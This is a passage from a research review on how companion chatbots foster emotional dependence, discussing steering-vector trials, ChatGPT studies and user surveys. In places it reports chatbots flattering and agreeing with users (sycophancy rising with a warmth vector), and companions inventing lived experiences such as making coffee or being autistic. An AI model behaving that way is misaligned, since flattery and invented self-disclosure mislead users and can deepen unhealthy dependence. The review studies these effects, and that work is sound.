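| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot seemed least authentic when it both praised users and agreed with them. It seemed more authentic when it praised them but kept to its balanced position, or agreed without praising them. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal at face value but suspect a strategy when several arrive together. Lower perceived authenticity was also associated with lower trust and less intention to use the chatbot again.

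The selectivity explanation of reciprocal liking would predict something similar, since a chatbot that sticks to its view on driverless cars at least seems capable of withholding approval. If this carries over to affection, a companion that expresses adoration for its user and never disagrees with her would be the least convincing kind, and training on approval is likely to produce that kind.

However, the differences are small, at about half a point or less, and the experiment barely changed how complimentary the chatbot seemed, which participants rated at 4.97 for the complimentary version and 4.81 for the neutral one. The complimentary tone also increased trust in another way, by making the chatbot seem more like a social partner. And an opinion about driverless cars is not very personal, so someone who doubts a compliment on her views about road safety might be much less critical of "I'm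 proud of you" after a hard week.

Participants in this experiment learned nothing about the chatbot's training or its owner's income. The results show that people can become suspicious from a chatbot's behaviour alone, but not how learning about its training or its owner's income would affect them.

Yun and colleagues came closer to testing that. Twenty-two adults, mostly in their twenties, talked to Day for an average of nearly a month. The researchers had given Day hidden strategies, such as pursuing one subject in depth or switching topics as if bored. They had also set goals for each conversation, such as learning more about a participant's feelings of guilt. In a final interview, they showed each participant these goals and the participant's psychological profile, which Day's software had compiled.

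Even before this, 11 of the 22 had sometimes felt that Day had its own agenda, largely because it asked so many questions. They didn't necessarily mean that it was working for someone else, since an agenda can also make a chatbot seem more like a person. One woman said ChatGPT agreed with her while she spiralled, whereas Day had changed the subject, which she took as a sign that it had a mind of its own. As in Sun and Wang's experiment, a chatbot that didn't always go along with the user could seem more real.

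Five participants, however, objected when Day falsely described doing something physical, such as making coffee, and one said that its talk of having had lunch made her feel less immersed. Another participant said that Day's talk of its feelings made her feel bad for it and changed how she behaved. People can apparently respond to a chatbot's expressed feelings even if they reject its claims to have a body.

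After seeing the hidden goals, all 22 participants reinterpreted their conversations, but some minded more than others. One called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". Another said that you don't need to know how a vacuum cleaner works to vacuum. A third would have preferred not to know, because he would keep looking for hooks. Twelve wanted to control Day themselves, for example by stopping it from digging too deep when they were tired. Even after reading Day's instructions, participants still described it as wanting and deciding things.

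These interviews suggest that revealing a chatbot's design changes how people understand it more reliably than it changes how they feel about it. But the participants were few and recruited through personal contacts, and the researchers were paying them to talk to Day. They learned about Day's conversational strategy, and its makers earned nothing from its friendliness. The interviews also didn't measure whether anyone had come to depend on it.

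None of these studies measured dependence after users were told that a chatbot's affection came from training on approval. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people who already use a companion chatbot to three groups. One group would learn how raters' choices had shaped the chatbot's affectionate phrases, another would learn how the company profits from return visits, and a control group would learn something neutral, such as how the app stores messages. Over several weeks, the researchers would measure liking for the chatbot separately from distress when it was unavailable. If the explanations reduced liking but left distress unchanged, something other than returned affection would probably be sustaining the dependence.

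## From liking a chatbot to depending on it

Liking and distress need separate measures because one can rise while the other falls. Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, as when someone enjoys a restaurant and wants to go back. But a person can also keep checking their phone every few minutes while getting little pleasure from it.

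A chatbot user may likewise find her companion less charming than she did a month ago and still open the app before breakfast, though that alone doesn't make her emotionally dependent on it.

The last step in the explanation is that liking leads to dependence. If it does, people who like a chatbot more should miss it more, and as a user's liking rises or falls over several weeks, her distress at losing the chatbot should tend to rise or fall too. Kirk and colleagues tested both predictions in a month-long trial by varying how strongly a chatbot invited a bond and repeatedly measuring liking and distress in the same people.

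### How the trial controlled warmth

Kirk and colleagues needed a chatbot whose warmth they could set precisely and hold constant for a month. They used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it picks the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one of these layers:

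steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) controls how strongly the vector affects the model. At 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive value pushes its replies towards the behaviour that the vector represents, and a negative value pushes them away from it.

To find the vector, the researchers had language models write pairs of replies to the same message, one inviting a relationship and one avoiding it. If a user mentioned a bad day, the chatbot might say in the first reply that it had been wondering how she was, and in the second it might list ways to handle stress. The researchers then adjusted the vector until adding it made the inviting replies more likely and the avoiding ones less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. They trained it on almost 16,000 examples and applied it at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that anyone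 can download and modify.

A persona instruction would have been simpler than steering, but users can override one. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models following an instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking behaviour, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people saw relationship-seeking behaviour increase steadily from the lowest dose to the highest, with little loss of coherence. The median model released in 2025 would fall at about 0.28 on this scale, between the unsteered version (0) and the milder of the two warm ones (0.5).

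### Four weeks of conversations

Of the UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the final day. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person kept the same dose throughout, and about 400 people received each dose.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned the subject matter. Half the participants chose from personal topics such as health, careers and relationships. The other half debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued in favour of each proposal. Separately, half had a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations, while the others had one that started afresh each day.

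In a second study, researchers gave 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool a single session and surveyed them again about a month later to see whether one conversation had lasting effects. They didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so differences between one session and twenty are weaker evidence than differences between doses.

The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones in the month-long trial. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

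| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
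| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

These averages fit the first prediction. People liked the warm chatbots more and were sadder when the week's conversations ended. They didn't find these chatbots more helpful, so better advice probably doesn't explain the difference in sadness.

However, the cold models actively avoided relationships, so some of each difference could come from people disliking a cold partner. Aronson and Worchel's comparison of praise with insult had the same weakness. Here the unsteered model provides a middle point, and the curves through all five doses show that warmth itself raised engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship, up to a limit. All three were highest with the moderately warm model, at 0.5, and lower with the warmest.

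### The appeal of warmth faded

In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, a month later, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

The warm models became less engaging by 0.17 points per session, and the cold ones became more engaging by 0.19. From the first session to the twentieth, the warm models' ratings fell by about 3 points and the cold models' rose by nearly 4. So slightly more than half of the warm models' lost lead came from people finding the cold models more engaging, and the rest from people tiring of the warm ones. The gap in helpfulness ratings showed no such change.

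Personal topics had a similar early appeal. At the first session, people discussing their own lives rated the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable and 2.6 points more engaging than people discussing policy did. Both differences shrank over later sessions. Averaged over the month, the personal group rated the chatbot no more engaging than the policy group did, and 4.3 points less helpful.

Kirk and colleagues argue that companies that train models on users' approval overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm manner later, because developers usually collect ratings after short, isolated conversations, when it is most attractive.

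### Distress grew with cold chatbots too

At the end of each week, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This was the trial's main measure of attachment and the measure closest to emotional dependence.

Agreement rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and by a further 0.61 points for each unit of dose:

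weekly growth in distress = 1.92 + 0.61 × λ

Distress grew by 2.53 points a week at the warmest dose (λ = 1) and by 1.31 at the coldest (λ = −1). Over the three weeks between the first and last questionnaires, that makes about 7.6 points for the warmest model and 3.9 for the coldest. The chatbot that avoided relationships therefore produced about half as much growth in distress as the one that sought them most strongly. Expressed regard can hardly explain the growth with the coldest model, since that model did not express any.

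The extra growth with warmer models only just reached statistical significance. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so the formula makes it look more gradual than it was.

This late rise has at least two explanations. People may not notice that they depend on something until they are about to lose it, so the fourth week may have revealed a bond that had been forming all month. But in the fourth week, "finished this week" also meant that the study was over. Some of the participants' sadness may have been about losing the study itself, which 93% of them said they had enjoyed and which gave them a daily routine that paid £12 an hour.

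A trial with a different kind of control group makes the second explanation more plausible. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed 183 participants for 21 days, comparing people who chatted with an AI companion with people who played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. A daily activity can evidently become a habit without expressing any affection. This result is only weak evidence about distress, since people can keep playing a word game without being upset when it ends.

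The warm and cold groups had the same routine, the same pay and the same last day. The routine and the payment therefore can't explain the 6-point difference between the warm and cold models, and something about the warm models made people sadder to stop.

### Saying goodbye and wanting more

People may agree with a statement about sadness just to be agreeable, so Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour. After the last task, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Participants received a fixed wage for the session, so staying to say goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Even so, 44% did. Their average distress was 65.6 out of 100, against 35.9 for those who left immediately, which suggests that the questionnaire answers reflected more than agreeableness.

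The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, but overall, people with warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. The rate was highest for the moderately warm model, but it was also raised for the coldest. Some users of the coldest model may have said goodbye out of politeness or in the hope of a friendlier ending. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other models.

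Participants' intentions for the future are closer to wanting in the strict sense. After a month, people who had used a warm model rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship, emotional support or social interaction from AI than people who had used a cold one, after adjusting for their answers to the same question before the trial. A single session had no significant effect on this intention a month later. Only repeated contact increased people's desire for AI companionship in general, beyond the chatbot they had used.

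Participants did not seem to be seeking something that had done them good. The warm models had no detectable effect on emotional health (mainly wellbeing, anxiety and depression) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). They improved mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold models did, but this benefit also faded. People who discussed personal topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

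Emotional health was about the same after a month of personal conversations as in the single-session study, but slightly better after a month of policy debates. This may be because the personal conversations took up time that people could have spent on something more useful, without doing direct harm.

### When liking and distress part ways

The averages partly support reciprocal liking and partly count against it. Users liked warm chatbots more and missed them more, and the level of warmth they found most appealing also produced the most attachment, as we would expect if liking led to dependence. Over the month, however, the warm models became less engaging while users' distress at stopping grew. Perceived understanding also fell, by 1.7 points a week on average and faster with warmer models.

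Average liking could fall and average distress could rise even if no one experienced both, because some people might lose interest while others grew sadder about stopping. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each participant, one for liking (engagement and likeability combined) and one for distress, which they treated as a sign of wanting.

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
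| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The largest group grew fonder of the chatbot and sadder to stop, as we would expect from reciprocal liking. The 23.0% whose distress rose as their liking fell are harder to explain, and the researchers regard this pattern as a signal that dependency may be forming.

Both liking and distress rose in 45.2% of participants, but about 40% would be expected even if the two were unrelated, because liking rose in 59% and distress in about 68%. Comparing the rows is more informative. Distress rose in 77% of the people whose liking rose and in 56% of those whose liking fell. So the two did tend to move together, as the second prediction requires, but distress still rose in more than half of the people who came to like the chatbot less.

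This link between the trends doesn't show that liking caused distress. Loneliness that month might have made someone both enjoy the conversations more and dread their end. The 23.0% also doesn't rule out reciprocal liking as a cause of dependence. A user might like a chatbot for its kindness in the first week, get used to bringing it her problems, and by the fourth week miss having somewhere to take them. Returned affection would then explain how her dependence began but not why it continued. To test this, researchers could switch some users from a warm model to a neutral one after two weeks and see whether their distress fell.

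Warm models made the pattern of rising distress and falling liking more common, with about 4 more people in every 100 showing it than with cold models. Personal topics had an effect of the same size. When a warm model was combined with personal topics, about 9 more people in every 100 showed the pattern than with neither. This combination is the closest to what companion apps offer.

These figures show whether each measure rose or fell, but not by how much. A man whose distress rose from 5 to 8 out of 100 while his enjoyment fell slightly would be in the same group as a woman who had come to dread the weekends. The 23.0% is therefore not the share of users who became dependent. The analysis was also exploratory, and cold models may have produced fewer cases partly because users tended to like them more over time, so fewer users had falling liking.

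### Beliefs about AI consciousness

Users who know that a chatbot is a machine have a reason to discount "you matter to me", but a month of warm conversations seems to weaken that reason. After the trial, people who had used warm models rated AI assistants as seeming more conscious than people who had used cold models did, with a difference of 11.0 points on a 100-point scale. Discussing personal topics also raised this rating by 5.4 points, and using a chatbot with a memory raised it by 4.5.

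Kirk and colleagues asked participants both whether AI seems conscious and whether it really is. Users of warm models scored 4.9 points higher on a combined measure of belief that AI assistants really are conscious, have emotions, know that they exist, feel hurt by insults and feel pleased by thanks. Most participants still believed that AI is not truly conscious. The difference in scores after a single session was 0.9 points and not significant, so the effect apparently requires repeated use.

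The researchers asked these questions only at the end, so part of the gap could come from cold models making people more sceptical. A chatbot that is cold for twenty sessions regularly reminds its users that it is a machine.

These results suggest that the second link in the chain can strengthen with use. A woman who thinks in January that her chatbot can't care about her may be less sure in February. But if returned liking depended heavily on believing that the chatbot cares, warm models should have kept or gained appeal over the weeks, and they lost it. Either the change in belief was too small to matter, or people tired of the warm manner faster than they came to believe it was sincere.

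Giving the chatbot a memory had no significant effect on how engaging or likeable it was, although participants noticed the difference, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had one and 33.0 when it didn't. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with warm models rated its memory 13.2 points higher than the others did. A friendly manner can apparently make people feel known individually, which the selectivity explanation of reciprocal liking treats as important, even when the chatbot remembers nothing about them.

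### What the warm models did besides expressing regard

The trial didn't isolate the effect of expressing regard for the user. The vector raised every kind of relationship-seeking behaviour at once, including claims of lived experience. Of these behaviours, only signs of personal investment in the user closely resemble telling someone that you value them. A participant could therefore have missed a warm model for another reason, such as its humour.

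The vector also changed how much the model agreed with people. On standard tests of sycophancy, its average score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Those doses are stronger than any in the trial, but the score rose steadily in between, so participants with warm models probably got more agreement as well as more affection. In the experiment on social sycophancy, agreement did more than a warm style to bring people back, so it might explain some of the increased desire for AI companionship in this trial.

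The drop at the highest dose is also hard to interpret. If being liked were all that mattered, more regard should have produced more liking. Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human, and suggest that excessive emotion or claims of lived experience put people off. The participants who objected when the chatbot Day talked about making coffee reacted this way. Suspicion could also produce the drop, since people tend to doubt someone who expresses too much admiration. Because the behaviours increased together, the trial can't show which of them caused the drop.

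Researchers could use a steering vector to isolate the effect of expressed affection. They could train it on pairs of replies that are equally funny, personal and agreeable, and differ only in whether the chatbot says that the user matters to it. They could then compare users' distress at the end of a month of chatting with and without such statements.

For some outcomes, the subject of conversation mattered at least as much as the chatbot's manner. Personal topics increased reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of a warm model, and raised the wish for future AI companionship by 7.5 points. The gap in reliance between personal and political topics widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of this effect comes from the questions, which asked whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice or wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions,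 and a debate about NHS reform offers less to act on. Still, with all levels of warmth pooled, people who talked about their troubles became more inclined to use AI for support, so a chatbot may not need to be especially affectionate to have this effect.

### A trial with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of similar length that gave less support to the idea that a warm manner creates dependence. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive and emotionally responsive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

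Participants spent more time with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day) than with the neutral voice (5.6) or text (4.4). Yet the revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they were assigned.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that both voices led to less emotional dependence than text, after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot each day. This adjustment can mislead because whether people were given voice or text affected how long they used the chatbot. Suppose an engaging voice persuades some mildly interested people to chat for ten minutes a day, while only very keen people chat that long by text. Comparing ten-minute users of each would make the voice look safer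 than it is.

The lack of an effect contradicts Kirk and colleagues less directly than it might seem to. An automated classifier found empathetic responses in 47% of the text chatbot's messages, 43% of the "engaging" voice's and 29% of the neutral voice's, so no condition in the trial was clearly the warmest in both tone and content. The trial also had smaller groups, with roughly 330 people for each type of chatbot, while Kirk and colleagues compared warm and cold models with about 800 users each.

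Participants in the ChatGPT trial also reported very little dependence, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. When most people are near the bottom of a scale, an effect has to be fairly large or widespread to show up. Milton and colleagues found that even young adults who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the items on such scales, so the low scores might also reflect how researchers ask about dependence.

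Fang and colleagues found higher dependence at the end of the month among people who were drawn to the chatbot as a friend, trusted it more, or thought it was affected by their emotions. Thinking the chatbot was affected by their emotions resembles the second link of the chain, in which the user thinks there is something behind its words, and being drawn to it as a friend resembles the third, in which the user likes it. But the researchers measured these perceptions at the end of the study, along with dependence, so becoming dependent on the chatbot may have led people to see it as a friend.

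The correlation between time spent with the chatbot and dependence could mean that long conversations create a need, or that people who already feel a need talk longer. Dependence after the first week strongly predicted dependence after the fourth, and people who had used companion chatbots before the trial were more dependent at the end. Differences between people may have mattered more than anything the chatbot did during the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using ChatGPT increased dependence.

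### Companion users and an ordinary chatbot

Most participants in both trials didn't have an AI companion. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI, then had 110 of them chat once a week with an ordinary chatbot.

The survey tested a longer chain than the one from affection to dependence. It ran from what users thought their companion was like, through their sense of having a relationship with it and how much they engaged with it or confided in it, to attachment and signs of dependence. The relationship measure, parasocial interaction, comes from research on viewers' feelings about television personalities. It covers mutual liking and feeling as comfortable as with a friend, so it is a rough measure of the third link in the chain from affection to dependence.

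The path that stood out began with agency, meaning the capacity to think, plan, remember and communicate. Users who credited their companion with more agency scored higher on parasocial interaction, engaged with the companion more, and reported more attachment and more signs of dependence. One of these signs was withdrawal, which the researchers measured with items such as becoming "restless or troubled" when unable to use the companion. The standardised effect of agency on withdrawal through this path was 0.25. If the assumed order is right, a user who rated her companion's agency one standard deviation above average would score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on withdrawal by this route.

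Belief in the companion's agency, its capacity to think and act, was the only belief about it that consistently predicted parasocial experience once the researchers accounted for the others, including belief in its capacity to feel. This fits poorly with an explanation based on returned affection, because a companion has to feel something to like you but only has to think and act to be good company. The distinction is imperfect, though, since the agency scale includes recognising emotions.

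The order of events is an assumption, because users answered all the questions in one survey. Hwang and colleagues tested 840 combinations of measures, and every path was significant except the 140 that involved whether users' disclosures were positive or negative. The most likely reason so many paths were significant is that enthusiastic users rate almost everything highly. The researchers also reversed the two middle steps, so that engagement came before the sense of a relationship. About half of the paths stopped being significant, which gives some support to the original order, but many were significant in both orders.

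In the second study, the ordinary chatbot, called Study Bot, ran on GPT-4.1. Its brief instructions described it as an AI companion that should listen, respond and keep its replies short. They included no instruction to express affection. After each weekly chat, participants rated it on the same scales they had used for their own companions. The table shows how many points higher they rated their own companions, on scales that mostly ran from 1 to 7.

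| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasocial interaction | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Preoccupation with the chatbot | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Urge to use it more and more | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Withdrawal | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Study Bot at first scored close to participants' own companions on several measures, fell behind in the second week and then caught up. By the fourth week, the gaps in attachment and preoccupation were no longer significant. Hwang and colleagues conclude that people can quickly form a companion-like bond with a general-purpose chatbot, without the human-like features that researchers usually treat as essential.

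On the measure of withdrawal, though, participants expected to be less troubled by losing Study Bot than by losing their own companion, and this gap was as wide after four conversations as after one. Withdrawal is the measure closest to emotional dependence, so the study shows attachment forming faster than dependence. But four short chats are very little compared with the months that many participants had spent with their companions.

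The early similarity probably came more from the users than from Study Bot. How people rated their own companion strongly predicted how they rated the new chatbot, which suggests that they brought their expectations with them. The later catching-up may be partly due to dropout. Only 84 of the 110 participants were left by the fourth week, and the less engaged ones were more likely to leave, which would raise average ratings even if nobody changed their mind. Study Bot also may not have been neutral. The comparison by Kirk and colleagues found that recent models are already somewhat warm by default, and the researchers who tested Study Bot didn't measure how much regard it expressed.

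A month is a short time in which to become dependent on a chatbot, but longer studies lose many of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Continued companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. But 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots, so whatever first attracted them had not kept them there. The people who didn't answer the second survey may have been even more likely to quit, or they may have been too absorbed in their companions to respond.

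## Other causes of dependence

People may keep returning to a companion chatbot for reasons other than its affection. They may feel understood, find that it relieves their loneliness, or feel that leaving would be cruel. Any of these could make them dependent even if being liked had little effect on them. But the chatbot's expressions of affection can also strengthen each of these, so evidence for another cause isn't necessarily evidence against affection as a cause.

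### Feeling understood

Intimacy between people usually grows in a cycle. One person reveals something personal, the other responds with understanding, acceptance and care, and the first feels closer and reveals more. Perceived responsiveness, the feeling of being understood, accepted and cared for, keeps the cycle going. If a woman tells a chatbot that she is dreading her father's visit, and it connects the dread to a quarrel she mentioned last month, she may feel understood even though the chatbot has said nothing about liking her.

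Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, looked for this cycle in two experiments in Italy, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*. In the first, 163 people chatted for eight minutes about whatever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot either warm and empathetic or factual and unemotional, while a third version kept its default settings. People felt closer to the warm version than to either of the others, thought it more capable of emotion, and came away with a stronger sense of belonging.

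The default version supplies the neutral group that Aronson and Worchel's experiment lacked. It scored about the same as the factual version, so the warm chatbot's advantage came from its warmth, not from people disliking a cold partner. However, a chatbot told to be warm may express fondness as well as understanding, so we can't tell from this experiment which one people responded to.

The second experiment, with 158 people, comes closer to separating them. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones adapted from the same exercise that Kleinert and colleagues used, and it responded in either the warm or the factual style. Warmth again increased closeness and was the main influence. The personal questions increased closeness only indirectly. They led people to disclose more, people who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive, and people who found it more responsive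 felt closer to it.

A personal question expresses no more affection than a question about the weather, so this sequence is good evidence that being understood can create closeness without any declaration of regard. The evidence for the later steps is weaker, because Telari and colleagues randomly assigned the questions and the style but relied on correlations between things they measured in the same session for the rest. Someone who already feels close to a chatbot may rate it as more responsive for that reason. Feeling close to a chatbot after one short chat is also very different from feeling distressed when it is unavailable.

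A chatbot can speed up the cycle by revealing things about itself. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review by relationship scientists, describes a three-week study that varied how much a chatbot disclosed. The chatbot's disclosures encouraged participants to disclose more and made the relationship seem more intimate. In another experiment, people discussed something stressful with a chatbot, and their stress fell most when the chatbot combined emotional validation with self-disclosure.

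These disclosures are invented, but they can still affect people. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One was an autistic 20-year-old whose family didn't seem to understand his autism. His companion told him that its own family had hated its being autistic too. He said this helped them relate to each other, and thought the $40 he paid was worth it.

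Expressed regard and responsiveness overlap, because showing care helps a partner seem responsive. "I care about you" may therefore strengthen a bond by making the chatbot seem attentive, even if the user has no particular wish to be liked. Users can also infer regard from attention, much as Condon's students inferred a stranger's liking from agreement. Another interviewee felt that her companion genuinely cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier. If she then grew fonder of it in return, reciprocal liking would have occurred without the chatbot saying anything affectionate.

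Knowing that a partner is a chatbot may also weaken the effect of its responsiveness less than the effect of its affection. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. How supportively the partner responded affected how people felt afterwards, but whether they thought it was human did not. Rubin and colleagues, by contrast, found that people value empathy less when they think it comes from an AI. The findings may differ because Folk and colleagues studied good news. Enthusiasm about a promotion is pleasant from almost anyone, whereas sympathy after a bereavement means more from someone who will continue to be there.

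Comparing chatbots that offer only responsiveness or only affection could help separate the effects of responsiveness and reciprocal liking. Suppose a user writes that she spent three weeks on a presentation and her manager talked over it. One chatbot replies that three weeks is a lot of work to have interrupted, and never mentions any feelings for her. Another tells her that she is precious to it and ignores the presentation. After a month, users should miss the first chatbot more if being understood causes dependence, and the second more if being liked does.

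Feeling understood may lead people to form a bond, as liking does, without sustaining it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants felt less understood as the month went on, while their sadness at stopping grew.

### Relief from loneliness

Loneliness could make people depend on chatbots through negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. A person can come to rely on a painkiller this way without being fond of it, because taking it ends the pain. Similarly, a man who feels alone at three in the morning opens the app, feels a little better and is more likely to open it the following night. Phoning a friend might help more, but the friend is asleep at that hour.

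Experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that AI companions reduced momentary loneliness over a day and over a week, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The news site Silicon Canals adds that feeling heard seemed to explain a substantial part of the reduction, so responsiveness and relief from loneliness partly overlap as causes of dependence.

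The benefit can be modest compared with other ways of expressing one's feelings. Silicon Canals also describes an experiment in which 1,034 Americans and Canadians reviewed their previous month, either with a chatbot or in a journal. Those who used the chatbot felt 0.15 standard deviations more socially connected afterwards than those who used a journal. A journal is also available at any time and doesn't judge, so this small difference is roughly the effect of getting a reply, beyond availability and privacy.

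The largest survey on the question, published in *Technology in Society* in 2026, covered 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. According to Silicon Canals, perceived emotional support was the strongest predictor of attachment to a chatbot. Attachment was associated with signs of dependence. The important elements of emotional support were feeling less lonely, which 40% of respondents reported, being able to talk without judgement, which 57% valued, and a sense of privacy, which 68% felt. None of these requires a chatbot to say that it likes the user.

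osna.fm's *Chatbot Bonds* reports that 60% of survey respondents used polite language with chatbots and 35% missed them after a period without use. Politeness may be just habit. Missing a chatbot is much closer to dependence, and so is naming one as a first choice for sharing secrets, as about 21% did. But each person answered only once, so attachment may have made people feel supported, rather than the reverse.

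### Loneliness without isolation

In the four-country survey, people with larger social networks reported stronger attachment to chatbots, which surprised the researchers. If people depended on chatbots because they had nobody else, those with fewer friends should have been more attached.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, found that among 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, those with fewer close contacts were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots and more willing to disclose personal matters to them. The link with companionship was weak, as network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who gave that reason. Single people were slightly less likely than others to use chatbots mainly for companionship.

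Other surveys also do not show that chatbots attract mainly isolated people. In data from six European countries described by PsyPost, chatbot use was related to psychological distress but not to how often people met others face to face. *From Chatbots to Confidants (2026)*, a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found that married people and people of higher socioeconomic status were among the most likely to use AI for emotional support.

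However, people can feel lonely even when they live with others. A married man with many friends may have nobody he can tell that he regrets having children. These surveys are consistent with the relief explanation if what people lack is someone they can confide in when they want to talk, without consequences. They are evidence against only the cruder version, in which chatbots replace missing friends.

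Relief also doesn't require friendship with the chatbot. PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?* quotes a researcher who studied lonely school students as saying that the students used chatbots mainly as tools for coping with negative feelings and did not primarily see them as friends. This fits the painkiller comparison well but is hard to explain by reciprocal liking, because a tool can calm someone without liking them.

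### Disclosure and wellbeing

If chatbots gave users effective and lasting relief, users would eventually stop needing them. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots often don't provide such relief, though the results can be read in more than one way. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, by 0.48 on a standardised scale. The gap was wider among those who used the chatbot intensively and among those who disclosed more to it. But in general, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing, so heavy use was not in itself a bad sign.

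The finding that people who disclose more to chatbots have lower wellbeing need not contradict the intimacy cycle, in which disclosing to a responsive partner should do people good. People in distress have more to disclose, just as people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, even when the painkillers work. Zhang and colleagues also included loneliness, social support and belonging in their measure of wellbeing, so part of the result is simply that people who lack company seek it. They had no measurements over time that could show whether the disclosure or the low wellbeing came first.

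Their data cast doubt on whether chatbot companionship can substitute for friends. People with smaller social networks had lower wellbeing, and the researchers found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship changed this link.

Many users also seek more companionship than they admit, or perhaps notice. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who donated their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. A user could therefore develop a habit of seeking comfort from a chatbot while thinking of it as entertainment. However, some of these conversations were role-play, which people can write without wanting affection from the chatbot.

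*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions (2025)* compared changes over time in the Reddit posts of Replika users with changes in the posts of similar people. According to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a summary from the Finnish research institute HIIT, the Replika users wrote more about relationships but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching can't remove every difference between the groups, and a breakup might lead someone both to install Replika and to write sadder posts. In interviews with 18 users, many had turned to a companion during loneliness or grief, or after a relationship broke down, and their reliance on it could then deepen gradually.

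Comfort from a chatbot may also foster dependence by making other sources of comfort seem less worth the effort. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* describes experiments in which emotionally intelligent chatbots made people feel closer to the chatbots and reduced their desire for offline relationships. A user who withdraws from those relationships has fewer people to turn to the next time she wants comfort, which gives her more reason to open the app.

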